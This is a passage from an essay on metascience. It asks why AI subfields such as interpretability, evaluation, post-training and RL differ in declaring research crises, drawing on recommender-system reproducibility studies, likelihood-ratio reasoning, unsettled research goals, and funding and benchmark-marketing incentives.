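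Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from four leading conference series that had proposed neural networks for this task. If code or data were missing, they wrote to the papers' authors and waited 30 days. They counted a paper as reproducible only if its code ran with minimal changes and they could recover at least one of its datasets, with its split into training and test data. Seven of the 18 met both conditions. The other 11 may well have had correct results, but the team could not check them.

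They then compared the seven methods with simple ones, whose settings they tuned with care. One of the simple methods recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. If a people chose the first item, b people chose the second and c people chose both, the similarity is

s = c / (√(ab) + h)

The constant h lowers similarity scores most when they rest on few viewers. Suppose two films have one viewer each, and it is the same person. With h = 0 their similarity is 1, the highest possible. With h = 100 it falls to about 0.01. For two films with 100 viewers each, 50 of them shared, the same change lowers similarity only from 0.5 to 0.25. Leaving h out therefore weakens the baseline, and at least one of the seven papers left it out.

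Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked best. It put the hidden item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. Another paper's huge advantage on film ratings disappeared when the team used the random data split that the paper described. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple ones but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method from 2011.

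In a larger version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues similarly found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods they managed to reproduce.

### How the field spoke afterwards

Researchers in the field paid attention to these results. IJCAI, a leading AI conference, included Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach's *Methodological Issues in Recommender Systems Research (Extended Abstract)* (2020) in its selection of best papers from other conferences. That same year, the field's main conference, RecSys, opened a track for reproducibility papers.

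The critics themselves then denied that there was a crisis. In 2021, Cremonesi and Jannach wrote in *Progress in recommender systems research: Crisis? What crisis?* that they saw "no signs of a crisis". By a crisis they meant a point at which researchers rethink their methods, and they were complaining that the field was stagnating instead of reaching one.

Cremonesi and Jannach could not reproduce about 55% of the papers they examined, even after asking the authors for help. Half of the works they analysed had used the test data to decide when to stop training, which lets information leak from the test into the result. Every affected paper gave this advantage only to the new method and not to the baselines. Cremonesi and Jannach warned that such problems "may prevent us from truly moving forward as a field". Although they said the field lacked a crisis, they came close to declaring one by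 the looser definition of a crisis as a fundamental and serious problem.

Jannach and his co-authors later made milder statements or avoided the word "crisis". Jannach, Pu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Recommender Systems*, an introduction to a special issue, that the usual tests "may sometimes tell us little" about how an algorithm will work in practice. Rook, Zanker and Jannach (2024) did write of a "reproducibility crisis", but they were referring to science generally.

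Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, found the same problems in newer neural methods that try to infer what a user wants to do. They got the code running for five of 13 papers, almost exactly the rate from 2019, and at least one traditional method outperformed each of the five. On a dataset from an online fashion shop, one of the five took about 33 hours to train, while the item-similarity method took less than three minutes and gave better recommendations.

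The strongest statement also came from insiders. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) returned to a 2011 blog post in which Xavier Amatriain had said the field was "doing it all wrong". They argued that researchers had since built more sophisticated methods on the same broken foundations, and that "standard practice has changed little". They wanted the field to reconsider what its research is for and whom it serves. This amounts to a crisis declaration, but it came six years after the first study and fourteen years after Amatriain's post.

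The reproducibility track has grown from two papers in 2020 to 22 in 2025, partly because it began to accept more kinds of paper. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026), this work has made research more transparent but has done little to widen the narrow set of datasets and tests researchers use.

Recommender systems are therefore a counterexample to the idea that researchers declare a crisis whenever their evidence fails badly. The field had losses to simple baselines, leakage and failed reproduction at the same time, yet for several years the people who documented these problems mostly didn't call them a crisis. The extent of the failure is less certain. Shehzad and colleagues warn against applying their results to the whole field, and they cite another study in which complex methods beat carefully tuned traditional ones. The counterexample shows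 that outsiders shouldn't take the absence of crisis talk as proof that a field's evidence is sound, but a single case can't show that crisis talk is useless as evidence.

### How much a declaration should change an outsider's mind

Crisis talk tracks failure to the extent that researchers are more likely to declare a crisis when the failure is serious than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

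LR = P(declaration | serious failure) / P(declaration | no serious failure)

When researchers declare a crisis, an outsider multiplies her earlier odds of a serious failure by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged. When they stay silent, she can do the same using the chances of silence with and without a serious failure.

Consider two invented fields, A and B. Before hearing from either, an outsider thinks each has a 30% chance of a serious failure. Researchers in A worry easily, and those in B rarely complain.

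| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a declaration if the failure is serious | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a declaration otherwise | 40% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a declaration | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated chance of serious failure after a declaration | 46% | 81% |
| Estimated chance of serious failure after silence | 12.5% | 26% |

Out of 1,000 fields like A, 300 would have a serious failure, and 240 of those would declare a crisis. Of the other 700, 280 would also declare one. So 240 of the 520 declarations, or 46%, would come from fields with a serious failure. Out of 1,000 fields like B, only 74 would declare a crisis, but 60 of those, or 81%, would have a serious failure.

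Fields like A declare a crisis seven times as often as fields like B, even though serious failures are equally common in both. The main flaw in the argument from premises is that a difference in how much researchers talk about a crisis can come entirely from how readily they declare one.

If interpretability researchers worry easily, their field is more like A. An outsider should then give their alarm only modest weight, but she could take some comfort if they went quiet. If post-training is more like B, silence there should barely reassure her, since it only lowers her estimate from 30% to 26%, but a declared crisis would be a much worse sign than one in interpretability.

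In an extreme version of field A, members would always say the field is in crisis. Lakens quotes the social psychologist Morton Deutsch, who wrote that "we are in a perpetual crisis". If a field's members literally always said this, their declarations would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and nobody could learn anything from them.

Nobody knows how likely a failure of a given size is to lead to crisis talk in any AI subfield. Estimating this would take many fields, or many periods in the same field, in which someone had measured the failure without relying on what researchers said about it. Psychology and economics suggest that the likelihood differs between fields, because they had similar replication rates but different levels of crisis talk. Four AI subfields and a control case are far too few to estimate how much it differs.

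A second declaration of crisis adds less evidence if it draws on the first. In field A, two independent declarations would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the estimate to 63%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 46%. In evaluation, Kearns's talk of a crisis relied on Karpathy's post, so the two should not be counted as independent.

A declaration also tells readers less if they have already seen the results behind it. When Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising SAEs, they published the experiments that had helped change their minds, so readers could judge the evidence directly. Karpathy's post gave no data, so anyone who took it as evidence was mostly trusting his experience with the models.

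## Are unsettled goals the cause?

If the size of a failure doesn't explain how much researchers worry about it, perhaps unsettled goals do, as Potts suggested. A fuller version of his argument might go like this:

1. When researchers agree on how to measure success, a method that scores badly has only lost a contest, and they can switch to the winner.
2. When they don't agree, a bad result could mean that the method is poor, that the test was wrong or that the goal was mistaken.
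3. So whenever a popular method fails, they end up arguing about the purpose of their field, which sounds like alarm to outsiders.
4. Post-training researchers have agreed measures of success, and interpretability researchers don't.
5. Setbacks of the same size therefore cause more alarm in interpretability.

For example, when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) steered models worse than prompting did, anyone who only wanted to steer a model could write a prompt instead. A researcher who wanted a list of the model's concepts could reply that steering was never the goal, and a colleague might wonder what the list was useful for. Nobody could settle that disagreement from the benchmark scores.

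"Unsettled goals" can mean that researchers disagree about what their work is for, what counts as doing it, or how to tell whether it has succeeded. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Doctors who treat back pain all want to reduce it, for example, but they may disagree about how to measure it.

### What interpretability is for

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that many papers called models interpretable without defining the term. His reading of the literature convinced him that the term was ill-defined, rather than that everyone shared an unwritten definition. Researchers wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, look for causes in data, predict how a model would cope with new conditions, inform human decisions or check for unfairness.

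These purposes call for different evidence. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real and arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who wanted to know how the model worked could correctly report the pattern and stop there. A hospital that wanted to use the model to decide whom to treat first would also need to know that the pattern could disappear once doctors relied on the model.

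Lipton also found that, across these purposes, people ask for interpretability when the score a model was trained to improve doesn't capture everything they care about. A company may want a hiring program to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but it can't easily turn ethics into a number for the program to maximise. If he is right, the field lacks an agreed measure partly because people turn to interpretability for the things they find hardest to score, and more time and effort might not produce one.

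Researchers still have many goals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists five separate practical goals. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% to increase trust and 52.9% to debug a model (they could choose more than one answer).

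But having several purposes can't be enough to cause alarm. Post-training researchers want models to be good at maths, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and can test each separately.

### What counts as interpretability

Researchers also disagree about what the "mechanistic" in mechanistic interpretability means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the term. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for the work of a particular community, whatever its methods, and others use it for all interpretability research.

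Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image-recognition models and wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps. His group then moved to language models, where researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been doing similar work since at least 2016. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP and published on forums that NLP researchers didn't read. In a popular guide, Nanda wrote only that mechanistic work "feels distinct". He counted one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with it.

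This split may have made some setbacks more likely. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had found by 2018 that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Newer methods face many of the same criticisms. Researchers who had followed that debate would have had good reason to test SAEs on random networks early.

The choice of definition also affects what counts as success. Suppose a language model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B". Researchers have found parts of such models, called induction heads, that find an earlier "A" and pick out what came after it. This meets the strict definition because it is a causal mechanism. But some researchers would consider it only part of an explanation, because they want to explain the whole path from input to output, including how the model detects that the text is repeating.

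*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to settle what counts as mechanistic interpretability by restricting it to falsifiable causal explanations of what really happens inside a model. Agreeing on this definition would help people decide which papers belong in the field but not whether SAEs are worth using, so disagreement over the definition is probably not the main cause of the alarm.

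### How anyone would know it had worked

Some interpretability researchers think it is too early to agree on a standard measure. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, March 2024) argues that young sciences should rely more on close observation than on summary statistics. A number can help researchers choose between a few known hypotheses, but it is much less useful when they don't know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the sun shines would not have thought of nuclear reactions, however carefully he measured its heat.

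They also warned that error bars and many repeated runs don't help if a paper's metric doesn't track the property the researchers care about. On their own team, summary statistics had made a new way of training SAE-like models look promising until people inspected the features.

They look instead for a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artifact of the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need a significance test when he saw cells through a microscope. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself this way. Some saliency maps look richly structured only because they copy the structure of the photograph. The readable SAE features in random networks are similarly misleading, and it took a control to expose them, so close inspection alone is not a safe standard.

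Potts sympathises with this position but thinks it has a drawback. If a field has benchmarks, an unknown group with an odd idea can get noticed by scoring well. Without them, he warns, researchers follow fashion, and famous groups get attention whatever they do. He started out in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky called his own 1995 approach a "program" rather than a theory, and more than 30 years later it is still a program. The benchmark *AxBench* brought Potts's own group attention, and he concedes that his complaint about Anthropic's influence is partly sour grapes.

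The history of SAEs supports both sides. Researchers converged on them with little comparative evidence, as Potts's warning would predict, but the metric they did share, reconstruction error, helped mislead Google DeepMind's team. A shared metric therefore has to measure something researchers want.

Finding such a score for explanations is hard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, points out that researchers can correctly identify one computation behind a behaviour without knowing how many others contribute, so they may not know whether they have explained most of the behaviour or very little of it.

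### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

People often call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's term for a science without agreed questions, methods and standards. Daniel Tan's 2024 forum post, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, accepts the label and warns that research in such a field may amount to gathering facts at random. In its example, researchers who disabled parts of a microprocessor one by one, as neuroscientists study brain damage, would get plenty of results but wouldn't learn how the chip works.

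Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems, disagrees. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Interpretability researchers took most of their concepts from computational neuroscience and an older tradition of neural network research. One example is the idea that many neurons can represent something together.
2. They took their methods from the same place. Neuroscientists were looking for the images that most excite a neuron in 1959.
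3. So the field has always had a paradigm, even if it isn't a very successful one.
4. Within that paradigm there have been two "waves". Researchers in the first studied single neurons, and ran into trouble because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers in the second turned to SAEs.
5. Unsolved problems have built up in the second wave too, and it has entered a crisis.

Sharkey is one of the few insiders who openly use the word "crisis" about interpretability. He means it in Kuhn's sense, applies it to one approach rather than the whole field, and tentatively suggests his own team's method as a way out. He thinks the March 2025 results from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the final setback that brought on the crisis.

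If he is right, researchers became alarmed because they lost confidence in a shared framework, not because they never had one. That would count against Potts's explanation only if the framework included a way to measure success. Sharkey says that researchers did inherit standards, such as showing that a neuron seems to represent something interesting, like Donald Trump. Many different methods can meet that standard, so it can't show which method is best. He also lists as an unsolved problem the lack of a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the main thing SAEs are supposed to find. He concedes that interpretability could reasonably be called pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as part of machine learning, which is the comparison that matters here.

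### Two proposals for settling the goals

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and her colleagues propose judging research by whether it helps someone make a decision outside interpretability. They would ask how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" would rate poorly on both. In a robotics project that would rate well, researchers traced a robot's behaviour back to individual training examples and removed the harmful ones. They got the best results to date with only 33% of the original data.

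Orgad's team also wants researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not just with other interpretability methods. They give much the same diagnosis as Potts, writing that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success", whereas researchers in applied machine learning get immediate feedback from benchmarks.

Moshkovitz and colleagues would start by defining what an explanation should achieve. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining the goal of an explanation. These figures are approximate, because the model agreed with the team's own answers in 88% of a small sample of 25. In the team's survey, 44.1% of respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, although most found explanations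 helpful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues address the objection that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could at least see their scores improving, while explainability has no "clear empirical signal of progress". This is a good reply, and it suggests that the missing signal matters more than the missing theory.

Not everyone wants to judge interpretability by practical results. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge methods by both understanding and practical results, the practical results will decide which methods survive, favoring those that beat simple baselines even if they explain little. These objections are evidence that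 the goals are unsettled, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding a model is a result or only a means to one.

### Why a shared score absorbs bad news

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that AI has advanced so quickly because of "frictionless reproducibility", which lets a researcher rerun and modify someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. This requires shared data, code that anyone can run, and a challenge, meaning a defined task with a score and a public ranking. The challenge gives the field an agreed measure of progress.

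| Missing condition | What researchers lack | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on people |
| Code that others can run | A way to build on one another's methods | The $1 million Netflix contest |
| A challenge with a score | A defined task | Exploratory data analysis |

Donoho wanted to explain why some fields progress quickly, but the same conditions also make failure easier to recover from. If a researcher's method drops to fifth place, she can download the winning code and start improving it that afternoon. She doesn't have to ask whether the task is worth doing, because everyone in the contest has already accepted it.

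Researchers without these advantages have more to argue about. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large study in psychology and cognitive science in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. When nobody can rerun the original work, people can easily blame a failed replication on the replicator, as Bargh did.

Interpretability researchers have a good deal of open code and free models. They mainly lack the challenge, so they are closest to the last row of the table.

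A shared score can also make a field too slow to react to bad results, as it seems to have done for years in recommender systems. Donoho himself warns that some contests are so close that meaningless tweaks can win by luck. He thinks a field also needs critical review by its members, so he wouldn't take a busy leaderboard as proof of progress.

### Three hard cases

NLP is the hardest case for the argument, because its researchers had plenty of benchmarks and still had an identity crisis. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the arrival of large language models. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried an early version of GPT-3 in 2020 and realised he could probably reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI felt that many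 of his colleagues' research problems had disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, someone asked, "Is this going to be the last NLP conference?"

Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that ChatGPT's "astonishing success" had triggered an "existential crisis" among NLP researchers. No important finding had failed to replicate and scores were going up, but many researchers no longer knew what was left for them to do. Potts, one of the 19, had worked a lot on deciding whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative emotion, and he said such questions had gone from central to peripheral.

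A shared score therefore helps researchers cope when a method fails, but not when they lose their goal. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that she wasn't concerned, because she didn't think anyone had solved language. Her response fits this explanation, since she still had the goal that others thought they had lost.

The interviews are limited evidence because the nineteen people were recalling events from years earlier, and some of the distress was about careers rather than science. But Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 26 NLP researchers much closer to the time, also described a period of "disruptive change". The trouble began before ChatGPT. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, said NLP was "already a field in crisis" when its members surveyed themselves in the summer of 2022. They were arguing about whether language models understand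 anything and whether making them bigger would solve most problems. Both are largely disputes about what the field should be doing.

Evaluation fits the argument better. Its researchers supply the measures that other subfields use but have no agreed measure for their own work. If two teams build reasoning tests that rank models differently, no leaderboard of benchmarks can show which test is better. Most evaluation researchers agree that their purpose is to find out what models can do, so disagreement about purpose can't explain their alarm. But evaluation probably also had the worst evidential failure of the four subfields, so this case can't show which cause mattered more.

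Reinforcement learning (RL) looks like a counterexample. In 2018 its researchers had standard tasks with clear scores, and almost nobody doubted that a higher reward was better, yet some of them wrote of a "reproducibility crisis". This was probably because they couldn't trust comparisons between scores, which depended on the random seed and on whose code they used. RL had a challenge, but it didn't fully meet Donoho's condition about code. When a setback casts doubt on the scores themselves, researchers can't rely on those scores to deal with it.

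The MATH-500 leak also made a benchmark less reliable, but post-training researchers could easily replace it, which may be why the leak caused them so little alarm.

### The version that survives

The table compares the cases. The middle columns are judgements about what most researchers in each field seem to have believed at the time.

| Field | Agreed purpose? | Trusted yardstick? | Public reaction |
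|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, 2025 | No | No | Much self-criticism, a few declarations |
| Evaluation, 2025 | Mostly | No | Declared crisis |
| RL, 2018 | Yes | Not for comparing methods | Brief talk of a reproducibility crisis |
| Post-training, 2025 | Mostly | Yes, after replacing some tests | Calls for reform |
| NLP after ChatGPT | Not any more | Yes | Identity crisis |
| Recommender systems, 2019 | Mostly | Yes, though critics had doubts | Little talk of crisis for years |

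Researchers are more likely to raise an alarm when they have no trusted way to tell whether they are making progress, or when they no longer know what they want to make progress towards. Clear scores alone do not keep a field calm, because researchers in NLP and RL had them and still raised alarms. Disagreement over definitions seems to matter only when it affects how researchers judge progress or what they are aiming for.

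The limited claim also helps explain why researchers in these subfields responded differently. RL researchers asked for more runs and better statistics because they doubted their comparisons, while NLP researchers doubted their purpose and asked what was left to work on. Interpretability researchers had both doubts, and their responses ranged from requesting random controls to deciding to drop full reverse-engineering.

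We could be fitting this explanation to the cases, because after any alarm it is easy to say that researchers must not have trusted their measure of progress. A fairer test would record how much they trust it before the next setback. Interpretability may allow such a test. If its researchers adopt a practical standard like Orgad's and come to trust it, the next popular method to fail should cause much less worry than SAEs did. If they worry just as much, unsettled goals were probably not the main cause.

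## Do funding and career incentives explain the difference?

Researchers may also declare a crisis, or keep quiet about one, to protect or advance their funding and careers. These incentives can favor either choice, though. Declaring a crisis can bring money and status to people who offer a solution, but it can also scare funders away from a field that has delivered much less than it promised.

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If declaring a crisis helps researchers win funding or advance their careers, those who declare one should usually have a remedy to offer, and such declarations should be more common where there is money for reform. If it hurts their funding or careers, researchers should be quietest where funders have little except promises to judge them by, and the loudest critics should be people whose funding and careers are not at risk.

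### How complaints become a movement

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross described how scientists organise for change in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). By their definition, a movement pursues a programme of change that others in the field find contentious. It is political even if its members care only about the truth, because the programme would change who gets power, attention and other scarce resources. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four main propositions, which say roughly this:

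1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
3. It is also more likely to succeed if its members have places to meet potential recruits regularly.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that resonates with people in the field.

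Calling a problem a "crisis" can help with the last of these, because a crisis concerns everyone in the field, while a failed replication mostly concerns the people who study that effect.

The theory also suggests why psychologists' complaints about replication had so little effect in the 1970s. At least one high-status researcher, the journal editor Greenwald, was already complaining, but there were no organisations like the reform groups of the 2010s to take up the issue.

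Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point but had not tested them across many movements. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he wanted to know whether some areas of science tend not to produce movements, and that case studies of single movements couldn't show this.

### Who paid for reform in psychology

In *Self-correction in science* (2021), Peterson and Panofsky apply this kind of analysis to metascience, the study of how science works and how to improve it. They report that organisations set up to improve science had received over $100 million in public and private money in five years. In their view, the idea of a replication crisis came from "a specific group of psychologists, data scientists, and open science activists" with interests of their own.

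If reforms lead journals to demand exact replications, researchers who are good at statistics and data sharing gain influence, while those whose experiments depend on rare skills may lose some. Peterson and Panofsky interviewed 60 of the scientists who review submissions for the journal *Science*. A physicist told them that if other groups can't repeat a result, the only question is whether the cause was incompetence or misbehaviour. A neuropathologist thought it naive to treat a failed replication as a refutation, because laboratories differ in ways nobody has identified. Some of those interviewed admitted that their fields had replication problems but didn't see them as cause for alarm. They were mostly senior people at wealthy institutions, so they also had interests to protect.

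Psychologists were already writing about a crisis of confidence before most of the funding arrived. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, one of the largest backers, became interested in 2012, after John Arnold saw a news story about Bargh's angry reaction to a failed replication. Nosek hoped for enough money to hire one junior researcher, but the foundation gave him $5.25 million to start the Center for Open Science, including $250,000 for the 100 replications that later produced the 36% success rate. These grants came too late to explain the first declarations of crisis, but they probably help explain why the subject didn't fade as it had in the 1970s, because they paid for someone to measure the problem.

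People can now build careers on finding such problems. Undark (2025) reports a complaint that metascience is becoming a "career elevator field" with the same hierarchies that metascientists criticise elsewhere. According to *What is critical metascience and why is it important?*, activists who want to change research norms and policies set the agenda for the rest of metascience. But about half of the social science findings in the largest recent replication project failed to replicate, and they would have failed regardless of who stood to benefit.

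### Critics who build the replacements

Evaluation seems to fit the first argument, because critics of old benchmarks often offer something better. Kearns described an evaluation crisis in a thesis that also introduced his own method for analysing scores. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test for AI in mental health, acknowledges that benchmarks can attract publicity and funding. It says the most suspicious case is when developers release a benchmark alongside a new model that tops it, though they may have a good reason, such as the old tests having become too easy.

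A new test also needs checking as carefully as the one it replaces. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, users, funders and regulators to study the effect of keeping some benchmark questions secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. Language models played some of the actors, so the simulation is weak evidence about real markets, but it shows how a reform that sounds sensible could make a particular test worse.

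The first argument doesn't fit several of the people who mattered most. Karpathy's post did more than any other to spread the phrase "evaluation crisis", but he didn't offer a new benchmark in it. Cremonesi and Jannach published repeatedly on the failings of recommender systems, so they had much to gain from declaring a crisis, but they said they saw none. A wish for money or standing may encourage some declarations, but having a solution to promote is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for declaring a crisis.

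### Conference tracks for opinions

AI conferences may also encourage researchers to criticise existing practice. Two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of introducing a new method. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined all 191 submissions from 2025 for which they could read both the paper and its reviews, and used a language model to sort the papers by main claim.

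| Main claim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An existing practice should change | 143 | 74.9% |
| The field should take up a new direction | 33 | 17.3% |
| A description of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| A prediction about the field | 4 | 2.1% |

Only three papers released a dataset, while 44 mainly criticized an existing benchmark. A person who sorted the papers without seeing the model's answers gave the same answer as the model 81% of the time, and the majority is large enough that this much error would not reverse it.

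Yang and colleagues suggest that career incentives explain part of the difference. A researcher who shows that a benchmark is faulty has a definite result to put on her CV, whereas a hiring committee may see a proposal for a new direction as speculation. They also suggest that reviewers prefer criticism because they can check it.

The study's own figures don't support the suggestion that reviewers reward criticism. After adjusting for the conferences' different scales, papers that criticised existing practice got an average rating of 6.24, compared with 6.29 for papers that proposed a new direction. Of the papers examined, 59.4% of the critical ones were accepted, compared with 63.6% of those proposing a new direction, but these rates are unreliable because rejected papers that had been withdrawn are missing. The suggestion about hiring committees could still be right, since the study has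 no data on jobs.

These tracks also make calls for reform easier to find. Some of the criticism of RL and explainability discussed earlier came from position papers. If a subfield's researchers publish more complaints after a conference opens such a track, they may have become more worried, or they may only have found somewhere to publish worries they already had.

### Who pays for each subfield now

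If alarm frightens funders, interpretability researchers took a large risk in 2025. They had no popular product to point to, and a leading team said publicly that its main method had disappointed. The best public evidence of how funders responded comes from Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works.

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, which Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, said would pay for more staff and better technology. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* dates its next round, of $50 million, to April 2025. That was weeks after Google DeepMind's team deprioritised SAEs, so the investors may have decided before the news. But investors had almost a year to read the negative results before the $150 million round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor in that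 round and lists Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt among the others.

Interest kept growing. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for about four times its February valuation. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches, and chief executive Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times.

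But one start-up's funding doesn't show how the whole field fared. Company laboratories, charities and governments also pay for interpretability research, and their spending could have fallen while Goodfire's funding rose. Investors may also have been paying for work that the setbacks barely affected. When it announced the $150 million, Goodfire emphasised that it had halved a language model's rate of made-up answers and found new signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. Goodfire's funding shows that public failures did not stop investors from backing interpretability, but it does not show that those failures did the field no harm.

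Post-training has a different kind of backer, AI companies that pay for it because it improves their products. They seldom disclose how much they spend on it, so outsiders can't compare its budget with interpretability's. Customers can judge the products for themselves, and a customer whose coding assistant gets more answers right has little reason to care whether the training taught it anything fundamentally new. A paper like Yue's therefore puts little of this money at risk.

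If the second argument were right, researchers whose funders depend most on promises should have been the most reluctant to admit failure. Interpretability researchers fit that description better than post-training researchers, but they were much more vocal. RL doesn't support the argument either. In 2018, Irpan and Rahimi were among the bluntest critics, though both worked at Google, one of the richest backers of AI research.

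### Benchmarks as marketing

Evaluation is harder to classify, because the companies that build models also pay for many of the tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned in announcements of 139 models in 2025, and looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. An author's employer is an imperfect guide to who paid for a benchmark, since a university researcher may have a company grant.

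| Developers citing the benchmarks | Authors in industry, all benchmarks | Authors in industry, 2025 benchmarks | Authors in academia, all benchmarks | Authors in academia, 2025 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| US and European | 52.3% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Chinese | 42.6% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

Baack and colleagues interpret the newer benchmarks as evidence that industry is taking over. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates any trend if companies cite their own new benchmarks for a few months and then drop them. Later announcements would then include only the older benchmarks that other people had adopted, so the older benchmarks would look more academic than they did when new. Announcements from several years would settle this, but the study covers only one year.

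The overlap between testing and selling models is clearer. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' scores. They also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators say it measures coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, while others called it a test of reasoning or of acting as an agent. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were each reported by only one developer, which makes it hard for customers to compare rival models.

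Public criticism of a benchmark didn't seem to stop companies from citing it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published papers contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in announcements came after the report. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks to tell a story of progress that puts market position ahead of scientific comparison. Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the study.

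Buyers may be harder to impress than this suggests. *More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of a model's quality, and bad scores influenced them more than good ones. Branford and Kraft think benchmarks keep their authority partly because nobody has a better alternative.

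Marketing gives evaluation researchers more to criticize, but it also gives companies a reason not to join the criticism. OpenAI was an exception when it publicly rejected SWE-bench Verified, though it may have wanted a harder test on which its models could show improvement.

### What companies do not publish

A field can also seem calm because outsiders never hear about its failures. A company that finds a training method doesn't work may keep quiet so that its competitors waste money on it, even if nobody at the company is afraid of losing funding.

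Suppose two fields each have 100 setbacks a year, and that university researchers publish 40% of theirs while company researchers publish 5%. If universities do 80% of the work in the first field and 20% in the second, and companies do the rest, outsiders will hear about 33 setbacks in the first field and 12 in the second.

Post-training probably resembles the second field. Most of the negative results came from researchers using publicly downloadable models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how many similar experiments failed inside them. Published scores don't help much, since companies choose which to announce. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Indian and global developers tend to report different benchmarks. When a score is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the model did badly, the company thought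 the test was poor, or nobody ran it.

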